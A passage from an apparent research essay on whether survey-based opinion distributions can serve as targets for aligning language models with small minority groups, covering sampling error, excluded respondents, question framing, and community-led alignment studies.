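The school-holiday example gives the minority's opinions exactly: 70% want schools to close, 25% would excuse pupils and 5% want neither. In a real country, a researcher would have to estimate those shares from a survey, and a survey of the general public reaches few members of a group that makes up 3% of the population. This harms steering most, because its only target is the group's distribution.

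### Margins of error

If n randomly chosen people answer a question and a share p of them pick a given option, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In about 95 of 100 such samples, the result falls within this distance of the true share. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and pollsters usually quote it for that case:

| People in the survey | Margin for the whole population | Members of a 3% group | Margin for the group |
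|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 30 | ±17.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 300 | ±5.7 points |

The minority's true "yes" share is 70%, but with 30 respondents the margin of error is ±16 points, so a survey could report 55% or 85%. There is also a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 answers "no", as 5% of the minority would. A developer who trained a model to match that result would be teaching it that nobody in the minority holds that opinion.

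Weighting widens these margins, because a sample in which some people count more than others carries less information than an equally weighted one. In the 2025 Pew round described earlier, the formula gives ±3.6 points for the 760 respondents under 30, but Pew's figure is ±4.1. The same proportional increase would turn ±18 into about ±21, and ±8 into about ±9.

Pollsters often don't publish figures this rough. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of polling Asian Americans* describes a common rule that pollsters report a group's opinions only if at least 100 of its members answered. A representative survey of 1,000 US adults would have included 54 Asian Americans at the time, with a margin of error of 13.3 percentage points for that group. To include 100 members of a group that makes up 3% of the population, a survey needs about 3,300 respondents. In the survey rounds behind OpinionQA, a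 group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute about 25 people to the smallest round and 102 to the largest.

Sampling error can also hide the complete absence of a small group from a model's answers. In the earlier derivation, a model that copies the majority answers "yes" 10% of the time instead of 11.8%. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of ±2.0 points at 11.8%, so a researcher couldn't reliably use it to tell this model from a perfect one. A survey of 5,000, with a margin of ±0.9 points, would probably be large enough. But the researcher would see only a small error in the total, with no sign that it came from leaving out the minority.

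Sampling error also inflates measured distances, especially for small samples. If a model matches a minority's true distribution exactly, its total variation distance from the answers of 30 members will still average about 0.08. With 150 members it will average 0.04. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so the errors can't cancel. A model that represents two groups equally well will therefore seem worse for the one with fewer respondents. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of respondents in each group, and warn against reading much into a difference between models if it is smaller than the uncertainty in the human data.

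### People whom surveys miss

A margin of error is calculated as if everyone in the group had a known chance of selection. It doesn't account for people who couldn't take part.

Language barriers exclude many members of small groups from surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *Polling methods are changing, but reporting the views of Asian Americans*, 99% of US adults speak English or Spanish well enough to complete a survey, but 32% of Asian American adults don't speak English "very well". In 2012, Pew surveyed 3,511 Asian Americans in English and seven Asian languages. Of those who chose English, 60% said abortion should be legal in most or all cases, compared with 35% of those who chose an Asian language. About a third of the interviews were in a language other than English, so the combined figure was about 52% before weighting. An English-only survey would have overstated Asian Americans'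 support for legal abortion by 8 points, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error. The same omission would have moved the national figure by only about half a point, so a pollster measuring national opinion can reasonably ignore it.

Some members of small groups are hard for surveys to reach. Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* compares two ways of recruiting Asian Americans for a survey in 2022 and 2023. Commercial lists of people with Asian surnames were cheaper than random sampling, but they miss people who changed their names when they immigrated or married. The lists also rely on credit records, which younger and poorer people are less likely to have. Adults under 30 were 16 percentage points short of their true share in the list sample and 9 points short in the random sample. Weighting can restore their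 share, but it assumes that the young people who answered think like those who didn't.

Online surveys of volunteers are cheaper still, but less accurate for small groups. In a 2021 experiment, Pew compared survey results with government statistics. Volunteer samples were wrong by an average of 6.4 percentage points for all adults and 10.9 for Hispanic adults, compared with 2.3 and 3.7 for random samples. One reason is that some volunteers lie about who they are. One research team found that over 80% of volunteers for a survey of army veterans had misrepresented their credentials.

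When a few respondents lie about which group they belong to, they distort a small group's results much more than a large group's. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 30 members of the religious minority. If 2% of the majority falsely claimed to belong to it, they would add about 19 people to the 30 real members, and nearly 40% of the "minority" answers would come from outsiders. The same 2% would barely affect the majority's results.

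Even a very large survey can misrepresent small groups. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* discusses the Cooperative Election Study, which is so large that researchers may be tempted to use it to study almost any group. Black people made up 13.5% of its respondents who said they had been victims of crime, compared with 26% of victims in FBI data. The FBI counts crimes that police know about, so the two figures needn't match exactly, but the gap is large. Weighting a sample to match the national population doesn't ensure that each group within it is representative.

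### Groups merged into larger ones

When a group is too small to report, researchers often combine it with others. The combined distribution is again a weighted mixture, so the largest groups dominate it. Pew Research Center points out that figures for Asian Americans mostly reflect people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino origin, and are much less informative about Pakistani or Laotian Americans. The larger groups also tend to have higher incomes and more education. Many people placed in the category don't identify with it. Connecticut Public's *5 things to know about a major new Pew poll of Asians* (2023) reports that only 16% of the about 7,000 Asian adults in Pew's later survey called themselves Asian American.

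OpinionQA inherits broad categories from the surveys it uses. Its options for race are White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "Other", so Native Americans share a label with everyone else who fits none of the first four. Its list of religions has no entry for Sikhs, who would have to choose "Other". Santurkar and colleagues do not define groups by disability, sexual orientation or first language, so a model could be badly wrong about people with disabilities without any effect on its group scores.

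Suppose a survey merged the religious minority in the school-holiday example with a second religion of equal size whose members answer like the majority. The combined "other religions" group would have a distribution of 0.40 / 0.325 / 0.275. A model steered to "other religions" could match this distribution exactly and still be 0.30 from the minority's, and no test based on the survey could detect the difference.

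### Refusals and "don't know"

Some people take a survey but skip a question. Researchers commonly drop them and calculate percentages from the rest, which is harmless only if the people who skipped the question hold much the same opinions as those who answered.

*The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (Berinsky, 1999) examined a case where survey answers probably did not reflect what people thought. In 1992 the National Election Study asked Americans whether the federal government should make sure that Black and white children went to the same schools. It first asked whether they had an opinion, and 35.3% gave none. Berinsky suspected that some of these people opposed integration and didn't want to admit it to an interviewer.

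He tested this with a statistical model of two decisions, whether to give an opinion and which opinion to give. After accounting for traits such as age, race, education and political knowledge, he estimated whether the unmeasured influences on the two decisions were related. They were related in a way that implied people who answered were more favorable to integration than similar people who didn't. The poll had therefore overstated support. Nobody can observe the opinions of people who didn't answer, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. But the same method predicted the 1989 New York mayoral election, in which race was a major issue, better than the polls taken just before it.

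Berinsky's *Silent Voices* (2004) uses the term "exclusion bias" for what happens when polls leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand. The bias doesn't always favor the same side. On welfare policy, he argues, poorer people are more likely to support government programs but find it harder to form a definite opinion, so leaving out "don't know" answers gives too much weight to opponents. Welfare is closer to the situation of a marginalized community than school integration is, because the "don't know" answers on welfare hid the opinions of people with less political voice, while those on integration hid an unpopular opinion.

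Members of a marginalized community may also decline to answer because they fear a hostile reaction. Suppose half of those in the religious minority who want schools to close don't answer for this reason. Among the members who do answer, "yes" drops from 70% to 54%, so the minority looks far more divided than it is. In the national figures, "yes" drops from 11.8% to 10.9%, which hardly anyone would notice.

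OpinionQA's alignment score leaves out refusals. The models Santurkar and colleagues tested rarely refused, in some cases only 1% to 2% of the time. A model could therefore score perfectly for a group while always giving an opinion on a question that a third of the group declined to answer. Pew's panelists answer online, which probably puts them under less pressure than an interviewer would, but Santurkar and colleagues note that the panel has had problems with panelists giving socially acceptable answers.

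Dropping "don't know" answers also discards information about the people who did answer. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analyzes 161 questions from 11 surveys and finds that the share of people who say "don't know" explains about half the variation in how confident the other respondents are. Two groups with identical percentages may differ greatly in how sure they are of their opinions, and the share of "don't know" answers is often the only sign of this in a survey.

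### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is oversampling, as Pew did with Asian adults in its 2025 round. Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* describes a March 2016 survey that had 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254. Pew raised the number to 543 in a survey of nearly the same size that June, which by the simple formula cuts the group's margin of error from 5.7 points to 4.2.

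Oversampling a small group makes the national results only slightly less precise. If a survey of 1,000 included 300 members of the religious minority instead of 30, the minority's margin of error would fall from ±18 points to under ±6, while the national margin would rise from ±3.1 to about ±3.6. But oversampling is expensive. To find 300 members of a 3% group by random selection, researchers have to screen about 10,000 people, and more once they allow for those who don't respond. Pew Research Center reduces the expense by sampling more heavily in neighborhoods where many members of a group live. Members who live elsewhere can still be selected, but researchers have to give each of their answers more weight, which widens the group's margin again.

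An organization can spread the cost over several surveys by keeping a standing panel of the group. NORC (2025), a US research organization, describes a panel for Asian American, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander communities that recruits randomly selected households and interviews in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Vietnamese. NORC says this offers 92% of the households a language they are comfortable with. Few groups are large enough, or interest enough clients, to support such a panel.

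Pooling several surveys is cheaper. Four surveys of 1,000 people would include about 120 members of the minority, for a margin of error of ±9 points. This works only if the surveys asked the same question and opinions changed little between them. Pooling also repeats any omission that the surveys share. Pew Research Center combined four surveys from 2015 to report on Asian Americans' use of technology, but all four were in English and Spanish, so the result covered only English speakers. Combining rounds of a standing panel helps less, since many of the same people answer each time.

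Statisticians can also borrow information from other groups, an approach known as hierarchical estimation or partial pooling. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

λ × (the group's own result) + (1 − λ) × (the result for everyone), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here s² is the sampling variance of the group's result, and τ measures how much the true shares of different groups usually vary. When fewer people in the group answer, s² grows and the estimate relies more on everyone else's answers.

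Suppose the 30 members in a survey of 1,000 give exactly the right result, 70% "yes". Then s² is 0.7 × 0.3 / 30 = 0.007. If the researcher assumes that groups usually differ by about 10 points (τ = 0.1), λ is 0.59 and the estimate for the minority is 46%. This 24-point error is larger than the margin of error that partial pooling was supposed to reduce. If the researcher assumes differences of 30 points, the estimate is 66%. Partial pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average over many groups, but it can pull estimates for the most unusual groups too far toward the average, and these are often the groups researchers most want to measure. Borrowing data from similar groups, such as other religious minorities, would do less harm than borrowing from the whole country. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for small groups if researchers state their assumptions.

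Communities can run surveys themselves. People may answer an organization they trust when they would ignore a pollster, and the organization is more likely to know which languages to use. But it will usually recruit through its members and their acquaintances. Pew Research Center warns that both methods miss people with weak ties to the group, and gives the example of a researcher who tries to measure church attendance by calling people on church membership lists. A survey of the religious minority that recruited at places of worship would probably overstate support for closing schools for the same reason. It could still be very useful for finding out which opinions exist, because coverage requires a list of views more than exact percentages.

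### Matches that come from evenly spread answers

Better data on people would improve only the human side of the comparison between people and models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed how little the survey answers of models up to GPT-4 could mean. In one example, they used a census question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. When "yes" was option A, a model gave A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. When "no" was option A, it gave A 0.80 and B 0.15. Rescaled so that the two options sum to 100%, the probability of "yes" fell from 88% to 16% only because the answers changed places. The average of the two is 52%, although most people answer "no".

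The preference for "A" was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning didn't eliminate it. After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

In the school-holiday example, a model that picks one of the three answers at random has an alignment score of 0.80 with the majority and about 0.68 with the minority, even though it uses no information about either group.

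Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this effect to explain some findings from OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models trained only to predict text aligned best with people who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Those groups' answers were the most evenly spread within their categories of income, politics and religion. Santurkar and colleagues had also singled out widowed people and people over 65 as poorly represented, and those groups' answers were the least evenly spread in their categories.

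Chance makes a sample's answers look more lopsided than the group's opinions are, and the effect is larger in smaller samples. Suppose a group's members are split equally over four options. A model that picks among the options at random matches the group perfectly, but its measured distance from the group will be about 0.13 with a sample of 30 people and 0.02 with a sample of 1,000.

These results come from next-token probabilities and may not describe newer models or other ways of obtaining a distribution. In the original study, three of the most heavily trained models fit the pattern only after the researchers averaged over answer orders. Flat answers can still mislead, as the Mongolian result for OLMo-3.1 suggests. But when researchers ask recent models for one answer at a time, the models are more likely to concentrate on a single option, which favors different groups than flat answers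 do. A model that always gives each group's most common answer is 0.30 from the religious minority and 0.50 from the majority, because the minority's members agree more with each other.

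## Whether fixed questions ask what minorities care about

A survey could reach every member of the religious minority, in every language they speak, and still miss what matters most to them. Respondents answer questions that someone else wrote, usually by choosing from answers that someone else listed. In the school-holiday example, the researchers ask whether schools should close, but they don't ask about attacks on the minority's places of worship, which may worry its members more. None of the answers they list mentions bullying. By offering the option "excuse pupils on request", they also adopt the majority's view that its own calendar is normal and the minority's holidays are an exception.

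A fixed set of questions can fail a community by omitting its concerns, leaving its answer out of the options, or using wording that assumes an outsider's view of the subject. Distribution matching has the same problems because a population has an opinion distribution D(q) only for a question q that somebody has asked.

### Concerns that nobody asks about

For example, American polls before the civil rights movement hardly ever asked about race, though from the 1930s pollsters asked carefully selected samples about capital punishment, foreign affairs, the minimum wage and much else. According to *Racial Attitudes*, a chapter on the history of these surveys, a massive compendium of results from 1935 to 1946 contains only one question that refers directly to Black Americans. Pollsters asked it after Eleanor Roosevelt resigned from the Daughters of the American Revolution, which had refused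 to let the Black singer Marian Anderson use its concert hall. The count may leave out questions that touched on race without naming Black Americans, but the gap is still very large.

Paul Sheatsley, who wrote about these surveys in 1966, thought they rarely asked about race because pollsters ask about prominent issues, and few white Americans thought of race relations as an issue at all. Questions about race became common only after Black Americans had organized and forced segregation onto the national agenda. The chapter finds that Sheatsley's explanation largely holds for the rest of the century. If he was right, surveys are most likely to miss a marginalized community's concerns when it lacks the power to make others pay attention. A language model that matched every result in the compendium could have had a perfect alignment score with Black Americans, but the score would have revealed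 almost nothing about their opinions on segregation.

When pollsters did ask about civil rights, they asked too few Black people. Gallup conducted most of the early polls on the subject, and it used quota sampling, in which interviewers seek set proportions of people from different groups. *Information about the Samples and Weighting*, an appendix to research on those polls, notes that Gallup deliberately underrepresented African Americans.

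The political scientist Taeku Lee, in *Elite Opinion Theory and Activated Mass Opinion*, the first chapter of his book *Mobilizing Public Opinion* (2002), traces the problem to an approach in his field that treats public opinion as a response to messages from politicians and other elites, and measures it by surveying individuals. This approach neglects opinions that form among ordinary people and then reach elites. In Lee's account, a stratified society has a dominant public and several "counterpublics" at its margins, where people form views that challenge the prevailing ones. Black Americans had such a counterpublic, with its own leaders. He finds that grassroots organizations and local protests made the general public aware of its demands, which then reached politicians' agendas. A pollster who took questions from those agendas would have learned of the demands only after the general public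 and politicians had.

Lee also treats letters from constituents as evidence of public opinion, alongside surveys, press coverage and presidential archives. Letter writers choose their subject, which survey respondents can't do. But they also choose whether to write, so letters are better evidence that a concern exists than of how many people share it.

### Who decides what is worth asking

The French sociologist Bourdieu (1973), in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, argued more generally against taking polls at face value. He thought the samples of his day were mostly sound, but he objected that every poll assumes that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

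Bourdieu had some evidence about how pollsters chose their questions. He and his colleagues searched the files of several French research institutes and found more than 200 questions about education asked since the student protests and strikes of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters often asked whether politics should be introduced into secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that the questions reflected the political concerns of people in power, and suggested asking who can afford to pay for a poll.

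The counts fit Sheatsley's explanation, but they don't show what working-class parents or their children would have asked instead. Bourdieu told his audience that the five questions they considered most important would surely differ from the pollsters', which is plausible, but he didn't measure it.

His best example concerns the claim, common among American political sociologists, that the working classes are authoritarian. On questions about changing personal relationships, such as whether people favor "non-repressive education", support rises with social class. On questions about changing who holds power, such as whether teachers should strike when their jobs are threatened, support falls with social class. Working-class people will therefore look conservative in a survey made up mostly of the first sort of question and radical in one made up mostly of questions about strikes, even if nobody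 changes their mind.

The alignment score also depends on how many survey questions cover each topic. Suppose a model scores 0.9 with a group on questions about personal relationships and 0.6 on questions about power. Its overall score is 0.84 if 80% of the questions are about relationships and the rest are about power, but 0.66 if those shares are reversed. A concern that no question covers has no effect on the score.

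Bourdieu also doubted that everyone who answers a question has thought about it. Lee describes a study that supports him, in which researchers asked the same Americans identical questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only one person in four gave consistent answers about the government's role in public utilities and housing, while 37% did about its role in desegregating schools. Opinions about desegregation were somewhat steadier, perhaps because the public fight over it was growing.

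Bourdieu also rejected the assumption that all opinions have the same value, because some have more force behind them. His example is an education minister who responds to phone calls and visits from the heads of important institutions, and who would act differently if he followed a poll. This is probably an accurate description of politics, but weighting opinions this way would badly harm a marginalized community, whose members are the least likely to reach the minister. Someone can accept Bourdieu's criticism of the questions and still want to count people equally.

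He also proposed that pollsters collect the positions that parties, unions and other groups have already taken and ask people to place themselves among them, instead of inventing neutral questions. That would help a minority with an active organization or newspaper more than it would help people whose concern no organization has taken up.

### Answers that are not on the list

Bourdieu observed that pollsters often leave out possible answers, and that they can't be sure they've thought of them all unless they run a preparatory survey. A dispute over the name of Washington's football team, then the Redskins, shows that it is hard to measure how much this matters.

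In 2016 the Washington Post polled Native Americans about the Washington Redskins' name, and 90% said it did not offend them. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, reported that the Post had interviewed 504 people and that the result matched a survey from 2004. Psychologists at the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, later surveyed more than 1,000 Native Americans and found that about half were offended. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the margin of error for 504 people is at most about 4.4 points.

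Stephanie Fryberg, one of the psychologists, partly blames the answer options. In an interview for Washingtonian's *A New Study Contradicts a Washington Post Poll* (2020), she says the Post's respondents could only call themselves offended, indifferent or not bothered. Her team used a scale from 1 to 7, so people could say they were somewhat, moderately or extremely offended.

Differences in answer options could in principle produce a gap of this size. Suppose 10% of a group are extremely offended by a name, 40% are somewhat offended and 50% are not offended. If everyone who is somewhat offended finds "offended" too strong and picks a milder answer from a short list of options, that list gives 10% offended, while a graded scale gives 50%.

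But the two surveys also differed in other ways. The Post interviewed people by telephone, while Fryberg's respondents answered online, and she argues that people are reluctant to express a strong negative emotion to a stranger. She also suspects that the surrounding questions influenced the Post's result. The Nation's *On the Shameful and Skewed ‘Redskins’ Poll* objects that 56% of the Post's respondents said they belonged to no tribal nation or could not name their ancestors' tribe. The Post's polling director replied that he saw little reason to think people had deliberately misreported their identity. The Post also defended its sample as random and national, and said it had been open about its wording.

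The psychologists' results suggest that the mix of respondents explains only part of the gap. University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* (2020) reports that 67% of people who often took part in tribal or cultural practices found the name offensive. Fryberg puts the figure at about 40% for those who took part least. In any mix of those two groups, at least about 40% would find the name offensive. But the Post may have interviewed people with weaker ties to Native American life than anyone in the psychologists' sample.

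A clean test would randomly give half of one sample the short list and the other half the scale, and keep everything else the same. Without such a test, a developer has two different targets for the same group on what is nominally the same question. If the answers are reduced to "offended" and "not offended", a model that matched one survey perfectly would differ from the other by a total variation distance of about 0.4, which is a large error.

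### Questions framed by outsiders

Both surveys asked whether the name was offensive, which makes the issue one of personal feelings. Arianne Eason, another of the psychologists, describes a different objection, that mascots lower Native Americans' self-esteem, their sense of their community's worth and their ambitions. Someone who believed this might want the team to change its name for children's sake without being offended, while someone who was offended might not care much whether the name changed. The Post's poll also asked how important the issue was, and 78% said "not too" or "not at all" important. This is evidence that many respondents had other priorities, but it doesn't show what they were.

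People easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. The journalist Singal, in *The Risk Of Progressives Talking Over Marginalized Communities*, originally wrote that an overwhelming majority of Native Americans wanted the team's name to stay. He later corrected this because the poll had found only that most were not offended by the name. A language model that used the poll to answer "Do Native Americans want the team to keep its name?" could make the same mistake, and a good alignment score on the original question would not reveal the mistake.

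A single word can make a question unclear to some of the people it is about. "Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Hispanic", and some writers and institutions use it for everyone with roots in Latin America. But *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports that only 47% of Hispanic adults in the United States had heard of it. If a pollster asked about discrimination against "Latinx people", about half of Hispanic adults would have to guess what the word meant.

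### What fixed questions do well

In November 2023, Pew asked 5,078 Hispanic adults fixed questions about the word "Latinx", in English and Spanish. The sample included an oversample of 3,554 from a second panel. Only 4% had ever used "Latinx" to describe themselves. Among those who had heard of the word, 75% said people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, and 36% thought its growing use was a bad thing, while 12% thought it was good. Asked which term they preferred for the group as a whole, 81% chose "Hispanic" or "Latino" and 3% chose "Latinx" or the similar word "Latine".

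Organizations, academics and celebrities who use "Latinx" would have given a very inaccurate idea of what most Latinos call themselves. Open interviews with a few dozen people might have corrected that impression, but could not have reliably estimated how many Latinos use the word. Fixed wording also lets researchers measure change. When Pew surveyed Latinos about the word in 2019, 23% had heard of it, 3% used it, and 65% of those who knew it rejected it. By the later survey, awareness had doubled, use had barely changed, and opposition had grown.

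Three quarters of the Hispanic adults who knew the word "Latinx" rejected it, but about half had never heard of it, so those who rejected it were only about 35% of all Hispanic adults (0.47 × 0.75). The 4% who had used the word, about 1.9 million people, included 13% of lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos and 9% of Afro-Latinos. Supporters say the word includes people whom the categories of man and woman leave out. The survey's analysis did not separate transgender respondents from others, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom this argument is strongest. The survey is good evidence against using "Latinx" for Latinos in general, but much weaker evidence against using it for someone who prefers it.

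Singal uses other polls to argue more broadly that journalists and activists often hear from highly educated members of a group and assume that the rest agree. In 2019, for example, many politicians and commentators called on Virginia's governor, Ralph Northam, to resign after a photograph linked him to blackface, some of them in the name of Black voters. A poll found that 58% of Black Virginians thought he should stay and 37% thought he should go. Singal doesn't think such polls settle what should happen, and he wanted the football team to change its name despite the Post's result.

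His use of the Post's poll also shows the weak point in this defense. He cited its finding that only 9% of Native Americans were offended as proof that activists were out of touch, before the psychologists published a figure of about half. People can use a poll to correct a group's self-appointed representatives only if the poll is sound, and both the options and the sample were in dispute here.

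Pollsters can also avoid many bad questions by testing the wording on members of the group first, and they can ask about subjects that matter to a marginalized community. A commentary published by the civil rights organization PRRAC argues that surveys on race leave out much of what is most important, such as questions about "racial democracy and racial despotism". But it acknowledges that the political scientist Michael Dawson asked much better questions about Black political life. The failures come from who writes the questions and what they know, so better question writers can fix many of them.

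### Starting with the community

Some language model researchers have tried to start from what people say they want. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reviews several of these attempts, which differ in how much freedom they give participants.

STELA, by Bergman and colleagues (2024), is the most open-ended. It brought together 44 people from underrepresented communities in small discussion groups and drew up rules for how an assistant should behave. One rule is that it "should not pretend to know the user personally". OpinionQA's questions, on topics like guns or trust in science, would not reveal this concern, because it is about how the assistant treats people, not what it believes. Peter and Devlin praise the format for giving participants space to debate. But STELA then merged what participants said into one set of general principles, which left little room for disagreements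 between or within the communities.

PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues (2024), collected 1,500 people's preferences among responses from language models. The researchers grouped the conversations by topic afterwards, so the topics came from the conversations and not from a questionnaire. Because the data link preferences to individuals, developers can also use them to personalize a model instead of looking for a consensus. But all the participants spoke English, so PRISM excludes many of the same people as an English-only survey.

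Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 900 examples for a dataset of harmful prompts, and asked them to label and comment on harms specific to where they live. This can uncover problems that researchers elsewhere would not have thought to include. It is less clear whose problems these are, because the team published little about the participants beyond their native language.

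People choosing between a model's responses have less freedom than it may appear, because they can't choose a view that none of the responses contains. Suppose a model gives reasons in exactly the same proportions as the population, and a member of the religious minority sees four independent responses about school holidays, each with one reason. The bullying reason has a share of 1.5%, so the chance that it appears is 1 − 0.985⁴, or about 6%. It would take 46 responses to make it more likely than not to appear. A model that always gives the most common answer would never produce it. When the reason is missing, the data would show a preference for one of the other reasons, and a reward model trained on the data would learn nothing about bullying. Developers could reduce the problem by deliberately making the responses different, or by letting people write the response they wanted.

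Participants may also hold back. Peter and Devlin cite research finding that paid annotators tend to put what they think the employer expects ahead of their own views. So hiring members of a marginalized community is not enough to learn what they think.

Developers may not act on a concern even when it reaches them. Huang and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an Anthropic model. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, and according to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. They regard all of these projects as consultation, because participants offered opinions but had no power over the finished model.

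Community projects also rarely produce an opinion distribution. Wu and Bodhwani include work centered on communities in their table of targets only if it compares the model with a measured human population, though they say this is no judgment on the importance of the work they leave out. A developer who looks only for measured targets will therefore tend to overlook research designed to find out what the questions should be.

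### Models trained on survey questions

If survey questions cover only part of what people discuss, a model trained on them might do worse elsewhere. Mao, Tao and Wang, in *MindVote* (2026), tested this with polls that users had posted on Reddit and on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They kept 1,959 polls and translated each one between English and Chinese, for a total of 3,918. The subjects are a long way from those of most opinion surveys:

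| Subject | Share of the polls |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle | 27% |
| Entertainment | 23% |
| Technology | 22% |
| Social issues | 19% |
| Careers | 9% |

The researchers asked 15 models to predict how the votes were split. Three of the models were versions that Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned on SubPOP's survey data. The scores below are 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, so higher is better, and an even spread over the options would score 0.701:

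| Model family | Ordinary assistant version | Version tuned on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.844 | 0.805 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.782 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that training on surveys damages a model's ability to predict opinion in more natural settings, but their comparison can't establish that by itself. Suh and colleagues built the survey-tuned models from models trained only to predict text, whereas the ordinary versions had been through instruction tuning. Instruction tuning would help with the prompts, which required step-by-step reasoning and answers in a strict format, so the survey-tuned models might have scored lower for that reason alone. Two of the three survey-tuned models were also slightly better at naming the winning option. Llama-2-13B rose from 36.9% to 37.8% and Mistral-7B from 36.5% to 37.0%, while Llama-3-70B fell from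 46.1% to 41.7%.

The scores by subject give the conclusion some support. In all three families, the survey-tuned version lost least on social issues, the subject closest to what opinion surveys cover, and most on careers. For Llama-3-70B, the loss was 0.032 on social issues and 0.059 on careers. Difficulty with the prompt alone would not obviously explain this pattern. But the differences are small in the other two families, and a fair test would give both versions the same instruction tuning.

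Differences between the platforms also mattered. Models from Western companies did better on polls from Reddit, and Chinese models did better on polls from Weibo. Translating the polls made much less difference. Translating a questionnaire into a minority's language is necessary, but these results suggest it won't make the questions suit the minority.

MindVote provides no direct evidence about minorities. Its voters chose to take part, and nobody recorded which groups they belonged to. The researchers also removed polls with 100 votes or fewer and polls that an automated filter rated too toxic, the latter partly to exclude very controversial subjects. Both steps make sense for a general test, but they would tend to remove polls from small communities and polls about conflicts that involve them.

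### Choosing an answer and writing one

The polls in MindVote still have fixed options. They can't show whether the answers a model chooses predict what it writes when someone asks for advice, which is how most people use an assistant.

Fixed questions may be a poor test of how well a model represents minorities. Liu and colleagues found that the same model can favor different options depending on how researchers ask. Wang and colleagues found that models' free-text answers portrayed groups the way outsiders do, which a multiple-choice test could have missed.

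When a model writes an answer, it must also decide which considerations to mention. In a multiple-choice question, whoever wrote the options has already decided this. Suppose a model matches the population exactly when it chooses between the three answers about school holidays, but always recommends excusing pupils on request when the head teacher asks for advice. Its written advice is then 0.60 from the distribution of its multiple-choice answers (1 − 0.3955). The advice might also never mention bullying, and comparing choices among the three options could not reveal that omission.

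Researchers could test whether a model answers differently in writing than in multiple choice by asking it about the same issue both ways. They would sort its written answers into the survey's options, measure their distance from its multiple-choice answers, and separately list the reasons it gives in writing. They would have to include written answers that fit none of the options, since dropping them would hide the difference they were looking for. If the distance is large, the alignment score measures how the model fills in questionnaires and is a poor guide to how it advises people.

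### Measuring what a questionnaire leaves out

Before using a survey as a target, a developer can check how well its questions suit a community. The developer can ask members open-ended questions about what concerns them, then look for each concern in the questionnaire.

The interviews should begin with a broad question, such as what would make life better for the interviewee's family, and should not mention the survey's topics. Interviewers need to speak members' languages and recruit beyond community organizations. Two people then independently sort the answers into distinct concerns, and some interviewees check the result, because an outsider could easily merge concerns that members regard as separate. For each concern, the researchers and interviewees decide together whether the questionnaire has a suitable question, has no question about it, leaves out the answer members would give,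 or uses wording members reject.

Suppose researchers interview 40 members of the religious minority about local life and compare the results with a general survey:

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | What the survey contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 30 | A suitable question |
| School holidays | 28 | A suitable question |
| Attacks on places of worship | 24 | A question about "tension between religions", which members say blames both sides |
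| Waiting times for doctors | 20 | A suitable question |
| Bullying of pupils who ask for days off | 20 | A question about school holidays, with no answer that mentions bullying |
| Food in school canteens | 16 | No question |
| Burial rules | 12 | No question |
| Time off work for worship | 10 | No question |

Three of the eight concerns have no question, a share of 37.5%. Some concerns are more common than others, so it is also worth weighting them. If n_c is the number of interviewees who raised concern c, the weighted share is

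Missing share = Σ n_c over concerns with no question / Σ n_c over all concerns

The interviewees mentioned concerns 160 times. Of those mentions, 38 were about canteen food, burial rules or time off work, so the missing share is about 24%. Another 12.5% fall under the question that lacks an answer about bullying, and 15% under the question about religious tension. That leaves 49% of mentions with a suitable question. A developer whose model had an alignment score of 0.95 with the minority on this survey should report that the questions dealt adequately with only about half of what the minority's members had raised.

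Every questionnaire omits something, so the figure means little without a comparison. Researchers should interview members of the majority in the same way. If 24% of their mentions also had no matching question, the survey would be too short for both groups. If only 5% did, the questions would cover the majority's concerns better. With 40 interviews in each group, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

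The number of interviews also limits which concerns come up. With 44 interviewees, the number who took part in STELA, there is a 90% chance of including someone with a concern that 5% of the community shares (1 − 0.95⁴⁴), but only a 36% chance for a concern that 1% shares. Interviewees may also not mention every concern they have. The missing share is therefore likely to be an underestimate for the rarest concerns, including those of minorities within the community.

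Researchers can also count the survey questions that relate to nothing the interviewees raised. A high count would support Bourdieu's complaint that polls impose questions on people. The questions could still be useful, because people can have firm opinions on subjects they didn't think to bring up.

Once the researchers know which concerns are missing, they can write questions about them and ask a representative sample of the community. The interviews can't replace this step because the 40 people who agreed to talk may be unusually active in the community, and the term "Latinx" shows how much the preferences of its most visible members can differ from everyone else's.

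## What representing a minority requires, and which target suits which use

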